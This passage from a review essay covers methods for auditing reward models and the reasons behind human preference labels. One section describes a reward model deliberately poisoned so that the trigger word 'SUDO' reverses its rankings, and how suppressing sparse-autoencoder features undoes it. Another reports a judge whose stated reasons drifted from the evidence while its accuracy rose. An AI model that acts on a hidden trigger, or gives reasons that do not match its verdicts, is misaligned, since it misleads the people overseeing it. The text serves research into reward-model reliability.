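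The researchers then looked at the language models from which the reward models were built. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words than Gemma did, while Gemma gave relatively more to communion words. The same split appeared in the versions that had only been pretrained.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. DPO's log-ratio score can compare any two models, so one can ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain ratio is unstable for tokens that neither model would ever produce. If p and q are a token's probabilities under Gemma and Llama, the paper therefore uses

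score = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p),

which is large only if at least one model might actually use the token. By this measure, "Freedom" was the token that Llama favoured most relative to Gemma, and "Love" was at the other extreme, next to a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tried.

The reward model's preference for "freedom" over "love" was largely in place before the model saw any labels, so an auditor can't infer from it that the labellers preferred "freedom" too. Preference training can leave such a preference unchanged if the pairs don't bear on it.

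### Why rewriting once is not enough

Beyond single words, auditors usually have a language model do the editing. Suppose they want to know how much a reward model cares about some attribute, such as length. The quantity of interest is the average of

R(response with the attribute) − R(the same response without it),

where R is the reward and everything else about the response stays the same. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, compare three ways to estimate it.

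The naive way to measure an attribute's effect on reward is to subtract the average reward of existing responses without the attribute from the average of those with it. This mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it. Long responses, for example, may also be better informed. The second way is to have a language model rewrite each response to add or remove the attribute, then compare the rewards of the rewrite and the original. This is better, but the language model also makes other changes. GPT-4o, which was used for the rewrites, almost always corrected typing errors even though it was instructed to change nothing else.

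Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back again, and to leave the original out of the comparison. For a response that starts with the attribute, the two estimates are

one rewrite: R(original) − R(attribute removed)
two rewrites: R(attribute removed, then restored) − R(attribute removed).

Both texts in the second line have been through GPT-4o, so both have its tidy spelling, and the tidying cancels.

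In one example, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. The researchers added typing errors only to reviews that did. A review beginning "It wsa great" scored −7.6. The rewrite began "Great to see", had no errors, and scored −5.6. Rewriting it back gave "It was great", which also had no errors and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. As the researchers added more errors across the dataset, the first two methods gave a growing penalty for vowels, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

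Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under the assumptions that the editor's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the reward separately from the attribute. The first assumption fails in the Canberra case. An editor asked to make "Canberra" false and then true again would write "Sydney" and then "Canberra". The first rewrite raises familiarity and the second lowers it, so the estimate for truth still includes familiarity. Rewriting twice therefore removes the editor's habits but not a property that always changes with the attribute.

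On leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than the corrected one for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. One of the models was built to reduce length bias and other faults in an earlier model. By the corrected estimate, its length bias had fallen less than it seemed to, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. I find this only partly convincing as an explanation of the wider evidence.

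A language model told to lengthen a response and change nothing else can only pad it, whereas responses that were already long often contain more content. Padding might therefore have little effect on a reward model's scores even if the model overvalues long answers in practice. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found problems with length in five high-quality reward models, along with sycophancy, overconfidence, and a bias towards particular models' styles.

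### Edits that should change nothing

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench pairs altered in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which response wins. Some changes were mechanical, such as wrapping both responses in quotation marks. Some imitated everyday noise, such as typing errors, and others applied to only one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program.

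Accuracy fell across models and alterations, often to below chance. Of the seven models that score each response separately, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations.

In a linear reward model, putting quotation marks around both responses would change both scores by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. When the marks flip a ranking, their effect must depend on the text inside them. An edit's effect on one response therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

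The mathematics pairs show that a reward model can score well on a benchmark for the wrong reason. In every pair, the correct response put its final answer in a typeset box and the incorrect response put it under a heading. Format therefore always matched correctness, as unfamiliarity matched truth in the capital-city questions. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. The correct response still ranked higher in most pairs, but the swap reversed the ranking in about a fifth of them.

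They also tried to fix this by penalising a reward model during training for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The penalty works much like a tied pair. The table shows accuracy on the original and altered pairs.

| Category | Original, ordinary training | Original, with penalty | Altered, ordinary training | Altered, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
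| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped with alterations quite unlike paraphrasing, but it somewhat lowered accuracy on the original pairs. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting may have inflated accuracy on those pairs, and the results for boxed answers support this. For safety, though, accuracy fell on the altered pairs too, so overfitting does not seem to explain that loss.

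### Same ranking, different reasons

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Jiang, Bewley and colleagues start with a pair that a reward model has already ranked and look for edits that reverse the ranking. They list 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and uses them to guide a rewrite that makes the preferred response worse or the rejected one better on that attribute. The researchers count the attribute as strongly relevant to the original preference if the ranking flips, and as weakly relevant if it doesn't.

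Jiang and colleagues' best example involves a request for private information about a phone number. Two reward models ranked a refusal above the other response. The first model reversed its ranking when the refusal was made less appropriate in manner, less relevant, less assertive, less informative or less sensitive. The second reversed only when the refusal was made less sensitive or less informative. They conclude that the second model's ranking depended on privacy and the first's on manner and helpfulness. The original pair alone could not have shown this difference, because both models ranked it the same way.

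The two models had the same architecture but different training data, and only the second had trained on the harmlessness data that this example came from. Across that dataset, their rankings of which attributes mattered in the winning response were barely correlated (τ = 0.16), compared with 0.60 on a helpfulness dataset. The difference in training data is a plausible cause, though the datasets also differed in other ways.

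A high flip rate can reflect small score gaps within pairs as well as a sensitive model. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 reverses a pair separated by 0.5 but not one separated by 3. The edits are also far from minimal, and they sometimes had effects that the attribute's name would not suggest. For example, making a refusal to help with bets on dog fights more disrespectful to the user raised its score.

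*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a stricter test when it looks for biases. It keeps a proposed explanation only if the reward model disagrees with people about the pair and the explanation holds under edits in both directions. This rules out explanations that merely sound plausible, but for "Canberra" and "Sydney", truth and unfamiliarity would both hold under edits in both directions.

### One edit, two kinds of context

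Making the same edit both where it matters and where it doesn't helps show which property of the edit moves the score. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, did this with a Mandarin construction, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which many readers see as a sign of machine writing. They found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in answers from five commercial models as in human text.

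The "not X but Y" construction is useful when somebody might believe X. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has just upgraded the CPU to no effect. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the contrast is only a flourish. The researchers classified 307 uses with a decision tree based on this idea. They judged 45.9% useful, 52.8% correct but unneeded, and the remaining four defective.

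They then made two edits to each answer. One deleted the rejected alternative and kept only Y. The other reordered the sentence to "Y, not X", which keeps the content and nearly the same length. If a scorer rewards the correction itself, the deletion should lower its score more in answers where the correction was needed.

The two language models that served as judges did not measurably distinguish uses of the construction that the context called for from uses it did not support. For both judges and both edits, the preference differed by at most 0.005 between the two kinds of use, and no difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original 0.63 against the version with the deletion even where nothing in the context called for the construction, and GPT-6.1-sol gave it 0.52. One judge preferred a sentence claiming that the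 footballer Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won", even though it described the sentence as "slightly odd logically".

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also produced the original classifications, which the researchers then audited. So the model could distinguish the two cases when it followed a decision tree, but its preferences didn't reflect the distinction.

Three of the five reward models scored unneeded uses of "not X, but Y" above the reordered version, "Y, not X", in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. The preference held when Peng and colleagues kept only pairs whose two versions had equal scores for general quality. A fourth model had the same preference, but weaker, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. Since reordering removes no information, the three models were probably rewarding the form of the sentence, perhaps its rhythm or its emphasis on the ending.

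### Looking inside the model

All of these audits treat the reward model as a black box. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines what changes inside the model when an edit flips a ranking, using three kinds of edit. In the first, a program finds the tokens to which the score is most sensitive, GPT-4o rewords the text at those points, and the process repeats until the ranking flips. The second appends a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. The third adds the word "SUDO" to the prompt of a reward model deliberately poisoned during training to reverse its preferences when that word appears.

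The poisoned model is the only case in which the auditor knows for certain which training examples caused the behaviour. In one example, where the prompt asks which US state produces the most peaches, the model correctly scores California above Georgia, but it scores Georgia higher when "SUDO" is added to the end of the prompt.

The paper describes all three edits as preserving meaning, which is too generous. One reworded answer to a person who drinks to feel better opens with "Wow" and is noticeably breezier, so a reader could reasonably think less of it. A response that ends by warning that it may be misleading is also arguably worse.

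The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell ordinary pairs from pairs that an edit had flipped. For reworded pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the classifier was 51% to 56% accurate with the raw numbers and 92% to 95% accurate with the sparse list. The raw numbers already contained this information in a less accessible form, since the sparse list is computed from them.

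Detection alone doesn't show that these entries caused the flips, since a classifier might just recognise GPT-4o's wording. Suppressing the entries is a better test. On the same data, suppressing those that the edits had raised most restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the pairs that "SUDO" had flipped. For reworded pairs in a leading Llama-based reward model, it restored only 29.5%, and it also reversed 14% of the rankings that had been correct on unedited text. A planted trigger evidently works through a few entries that can be found and suppressed. Ordinary sensitivity to wording seems to be spread much more widely, so it may not be possible to trace a reworded sentence's change in score to one or a few of its properties.

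### Which pairs taught it?

An audit of a single finished model can't show which training pairs gave it a preference, because that depends on how the model would have turned out without them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, approached this by training the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. They then measured

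memorisation = average probability of the correct label when the pair was in training − average when it was not.

If models rank a pair correctly with probability 0.9 when trained on it and 0.3 when trained without it, the pair's memorisation score is 0.6. They have learned that pair's label without learning a general pattern that would let them predict it.

They did this for two datasets of human preferences with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. The models tended to predict unseen pairs well when the preferred response was longer, more complex or more compliant with the request. They had to memorise pairs that broke these patterns. In one dataset, some of the most memorised pairs had a very brief preferred response, sometimes a single word. A pair in which a correct one-word answer beats a long wrong one should teach a model to reward correctness over length, but these models seem to have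 stored many such pairs as exceptions.

The models also memorised facts about how the datasets were made. In one, the strongest influence was which of 21 language models had written each response. In the other, it mattered whether the labeller had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Training on a pair helped more when the human preference was strong than when it was close. Verhoeven and colleagues regard this as a waste, since a good model should be able to get the obvious cases right without training on them. However, the training objective for the first dataset used the strength of the preference, so some of this effect is expected.

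Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causes. They held out whole groups of labellers, with all their pairs, but never removed just one kind of pair to see what the model stopped preferring. The Mandarin study also leaves the cause uncertain. In two public preference datasets, preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than rejected ones to contain "not X, but Y", and the construction became more common at each later stage of training that the researchers could compare. This is consistent with preference data teaching the habit, but the stages differed in many other ways. Peng and colleagues propose testing this by editing the construction in or out of matched preference pairs and retraining several times with different random seeds, while keeping the starting model, data sources and prompts fixed.

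## Evidence from labellers: whose reason a preference records

Tracing a reward model's tendencies back to its training pairs doesn't explain why people labelled those pairs as they did. Even perfect inference from the labels would recover only the reason the labellers acted on, which may not be the one the developer intended.

### A labeller who thinks Sydney is the capital

Suppose a labeller wants to reward true answers but believes that Sydney is Australia's capital. Given the one-token pair, this person chooses Sydney and would say that they chose the true answer, but they chose it because it agreed with their own belief. The two responses are otherwise identical, so no other difference can outweigh the mistake.

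In the earlier example, a labeller who gave weights of 2 to agreement with belief and 0.5 to familiarity chose Canberra 81.8% of the time if they knew it was the capital and 7.6% if they thought Sydney was. If 60% of labellers are mistaken, Canberra wins 0.4 × 81.8% + 0.6 × 7.6% = 37.3% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores Sydney 0.52 higher than Canberra. More labels only make the estimate of this mistaken preference more precise, reducing the standard error of the 37.3% from about five percentage points with 100 labels to half a point with 10,000.

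Sydney wins most comparisons once about 43% of labellers are wrong. They don't need to be a majority because the others slightly prefer famous names.

Adding more questions that these labellers get wrong only teaches the reward model to predict what people like them think is true.

### Why choices leave motives open

The label for Sydney has at least two explanations. The labeller may want true answers and be misinformed, or may know the capital and prefer the famous name. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this ambiguity is. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

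They then suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Any reward function still fits, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a labeller's choice doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they find absurd explanations among the simplest. In one, the labeller wants nothing and clicks on Sydney regardless. In another, the labeller wants to do exactly what they did and does it perfectly. In a third, the labeller wants to avoid whatever they did and always picks the worst option. Each takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Simplicity can't even distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person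 wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want.

They prove these results for any reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that sensible explanations are longer, since these have to specify how large each human bias is and when it operates.

To rule out the absurd explanations, we have to assume something about people that we can't learn by observing their behaviour. The Bradley–Terry model is one such assumption. It excludes labellers who always pick the worst option, but it also treats every consistent mistake as a preference, so it implies that people who keep choosing Sydney value something about Sydney. Better assumptions are easy to find in practice, though they also come from outside the labels. Most people would guess that a labeller who keeps choosing Sydney is misinformed, and Lang and colleagues' method explicitly models what labellers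 believe.

### When reasons can be recovered

In philosophy, Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, distinguish motivating reasons, which affect what a person prefers, from normative reasons, which affect what the person ought to prefer. Operative and intended reasons differ in roughly the same way. Their theory has two axioms:

- If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the person is indifferent between them.
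- If a new reason starts to motivate the person but is true of neither option, the preference between the two stays the same.

They prove that both axioms hold exactly when a single ranking of combinations of reasons generates all of the person's preferences. This ranking is essentially unique, but finding it requires the person's preferences in every motivational state. In one example, a person compares health policies by whether care is available to everyone and whether it is cheap for that person. The theorist needs to know how the person ranks the policies when both considerations matter to them, when only one does, and when neither does. A preference dataset records the choices each labeller made, but not the motivational state they were in.

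The ranking can also be circular if the options don't vary enough. Dietrich and List imagine a market where every car has exactly two of three properties: fast, big and environmentally friendly. A person's preferences may then imply that speed outweighs size, size outweighs environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness outweighs speed. This can't happen if every combination of reasons that can occur together also occurs in some option without any other reasons. The condition resembles Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's latent positivity. For capital-city questions, meeting it would mean adding answers that are neither true nor famous, such as an obscure Australian town.

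Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, point out that the properties a person cares about are not observable and can at best be inferred from the person's choices. In one of their examples, a dinner guest named Pauline likes large fruit but thinks it impolite to take the last of any kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, as somebody who liked small fruit would. If the host adds a second big banana, she takes a banana.

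A theorist who listed size as the only possible reason could not explain both choices, since both baskets offer the same sizes. The choices would violate one of the paper's axioms, showing that the list was incomplete. The capital and largest-city questions together show the same for a list that includes only familiarity.

A list of properties that fits a person's choices may still contain the wrong property. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste. If the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a theory that this person cares only about the colour of the cup predicts every choice correctly. One could require that the listed properties be the person's actual reasons, but Schwarz notes that a theory with this requirement can no longer explain what makes something a reason.

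### An average that may be nobody's

Preference datasets usually pool labels from many people, who may have different reasons for their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they followed.

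Bradley–Terry training on pooled labels provably ranks responses by Borda count, which here means a response's average probability of beating another response. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal coverage of all pairs and a model that can give any response any score.

When labellers judge by different criteria, a reward model can learn a ranking that none of them holds. Suppose answer X is precise but curt, Y is roughly right and friendly, and Z is wrong and friendly. Sixty percent of labellers care only about accuracy and rank them X, Y, Z. The other 40% put friendliness first and accuracy second, so they rank them Y, Z, X. On average, X wins 60% of its comparisons, Y 70% and Z 20%, so the reward model ranks them Y, X, Z. Its fitted scores also imply that 58% of labellers prefer Y to X, although 60% prefer X.

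Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In the paper's example, an assistant advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers each high-income user's benefit by 1 unit and raises each low-income user's by 10. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, yet the answer that mentions it loses four comparisons out of five.

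Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons. Preference learning can recover it if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every response. A widespread false belief doesn't add noise of this sort, because it always favours the same answer.

They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels. The model trained on both preferred it for 25.1%, although no labeller had been asked to compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness.

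Their proposed method gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of one score. In one version, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in reward with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with both. Developers can use a drop like this to detect that their labellers are applying different standards. They can't use it to tell who is right about Canberra, or to detect a mistake that every labeller makes.

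### Training on a stated reason

A choice alone doesn't show the labeller's reason, so developers could ask for it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for robots called ReCouPLe. In the paper's example, a robot has to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the labeller always prefers the red one. A reward model that has learned to reward red will fail when the large box is blue. ReCouPLe adds a sentence to the label giving the reason, such as "because it picks up the large box".

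A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable encoder turns the robot's recorded behaviour into a vector φ, and the reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason,

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ,

and a remainder, φ⊥, at right angles to it. Each part contributes to the reward. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the contribution from φ∥ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, a penalty also pushes the two behaviours' contributions from φ⊥ to be equal. A further term stops the reason from taking over the whole reward.

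For example, suppose two behaviours differ by (1, 1), the reason points along the first coordinate, and θ is (1, 1). The reward difference is 2, with each coordinate contributing 1. Training has to fit the preference using only the first coordinate's contribution, while the penalty shrinks the second's toward zero.

Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with two cubes of different sizes and colours. In training, the larger cube was always red when the robot's task was to pick it up and blue when the task was to push it. The test swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models trained on camera images preferred the correct behaviour after the swap.

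| Training method | Pick, two tasks | Push, two tasks | Pick, four tasks | Push, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 16.7% | 67.3% | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 29.0% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 96.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 70.7% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 100% |

At 16.7%, the first model was mostly following colour, even though its task description mentioned the larger cube. ReCouPLe's advantage was smaller when the models received numerical descriptions of the scene. Its accuracy on picking with two tasks was then 82.0%, compared with 60.0% for preferences only. With four tasks, the figures were 77.3% and 70.7%. When only a quarter of the pairs in the two-task setting had reasons, ReCouPLe still reached 78.3%.

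The stated reason probably only partly explains the result. It specifies a direction, but the encoder learns from the same pairs which features of the behaviour to place along that direction. If the larger cube had been red in every task, an encoder that placed redness along "the cube is larger" would have fitted the training data perfectly. Because the colours were opposite in the two tasks, size was the simplest property that fitted the stated reason in both. Similarly, attaching "because it is true" to a thousand capital-city pairs with famous wrong answers could teach a model that "true" means unfamiliar. Adding largest-city pairs with the same stated reason would help prevent this.

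A program also generated all the preferences and reasons, so the reasons were always accurate. Hwang and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, since real explanations may be unreliable.

### Can people report their reasons?

Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can accurately report the reasons for their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people chose between photographs of faces, and researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for a rejected one. Most people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

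Wu applied the same method to preference labelling. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. In 91% of these 200 cases, the person did not object to the swap in their written justification.

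One participant chose an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". If a developer had collected this explanation along with the original label, it would have been worse than having no explanation.

The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap, and another nine didn't object at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications matched the response the person had originally chosen. Many of the original preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

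Wu also excluded near-identical pairs, so the experiment can't show what would happen with one-token pairs. People who know Australia's capital would presumably notice if "Canberra" became "Sydney", but might easily miss a change from "big" to "large".

The swaps came after participants had chosen, so they cast doubt on the explanations more than on the labels. To study bad labels, Wu separately swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF's training pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs reduced the reward model's average score lead for the preferred response but lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 16.3% halved the lead for a small model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for a larger one.

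The Bradley–Terry model predicts the stable accuracy that Wu regards as a worrying blind spot. If labellers split 73.1% to 26.9% and a quarter of the labels are swapped, the split becomes 61.6% to 38.4%. The fitted score difference falls from 1 to 0.47, but the order stays the same until half the labels are swapped. Random errors therefore mostly make a reward model less confident. A shared belief that Sydney is Australia's capital is more harmful because all the errors favour the same answer, which can reverse the order. Swapping labels on the closest pairs also did much more damage than swapping the same number on clear-cut pairs.

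### Training a judge to find the differences that matter

Another option is to have a model write out the reasons. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judging model to explain its reasoning before it chooses between two responses. The model first lists the differences between the responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria and compares the responses on each one.

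A larger language model wrote the training demonstrations. It wrote the criteria from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the responses, which made it harder to invent criteria that favoured a particular winner. Chen and colleagues discarded demonstrations whose verdict did not match the dataset's label. They used the material differences and criteria from the rest as reference evidence in a second stage of training, by reinforcement learning.

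In that stage, the judge's reward is zero if its verdict is wrong. If the verdict is right, the reward depends on how well the judge's claims match the reference evidence. Each claim can match only one reference point, and claims beyond the number of reference points don't count. For example, if there are three reference points and the judge makes five claims, only the first three count. If their match scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, the reward is 0.5. Without these limits, the judge could get a higher reward by listing every difference or by making one vague claim that matched everything.

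Chen and colleagues tested the judge on HelpSteer3 pairs on which the human annotators had agreed.

| Training | Correct verdicts | Reference evidence found | Correct verdicts without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Further training, verdict only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Further training, verdict and evidence | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge slightly more accurate, but its stated reasons moved away from the reference evidence. This is direct evidence that a model can fit labels better while giving worse reasons for them. Rewarding the judge's evidence as well as its verdict raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 71.8% to 76.1%.

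A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference evidence that Chen and colleagues describe as the reasons humans agreed on. It worked from pairs on which people had agreed about the winner. Under the judge's instructions, style, length and decorative formatting also don't matter unless the prompt asks for them. If annotators had chosen an answer for its neat layout, the judge would have learned to give some other reason. The method therefore teaches the reason the developers intended, much as Crome's edited pairs do.

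This can be an advantage when labellers are mistaken. If they preferred Sydney as the capital of Australia, a language model that gets this fact right would choose Canberra, and the pair would drop out of the training data. But this would correct only errors about facts that the language model gets right.

The judge's written reasons might not determine its verdict, even though it writes them first. One could test this by editing the list of differences and checking whether the verdict changes.

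### Invented reasons and measured gains

These gains don't refute the objection that people invent reasons after choosing, because ReCouPLe's reasons were correct by design and RightDiff's came from language models following the developers' rules. The results show that accurate reasons can help a model learn from ambiguous pairs, but not that labellers can accurately report why they chose as they did. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the order of the questions can change people's judgements about their own values.

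The objection is strong against using explanations to learn why a labeller chose a response, but weaker against using them to check labels. A labeller who writes "Sydney is the capital" may or may not have chosen Sydney because of that belief. Either way, the explanation contains a mistake that the label alone would not show, and anyone who looks up the claim can discard the label.

Developers would need to be careful about training directly on such explanations. Schwarz distinguishes what people ultimately value from the facts that connect an option to it. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but the person values staying dry. Similarly, a labeller might justify choosing Canberra by writing that Parliament sits there. Parliament's location is good evidence for the answer, but the developer wants a reward model that rewards truth rather than mentions of Parliament.

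Checking explanations works less well for tone or helpfulness, where there is often nothing to look up. Wu suggests that labellers could state their criteria before choosing. This would prevent them from inventing criteria afterwards to fit the choice, though they might still choose for some other reason.
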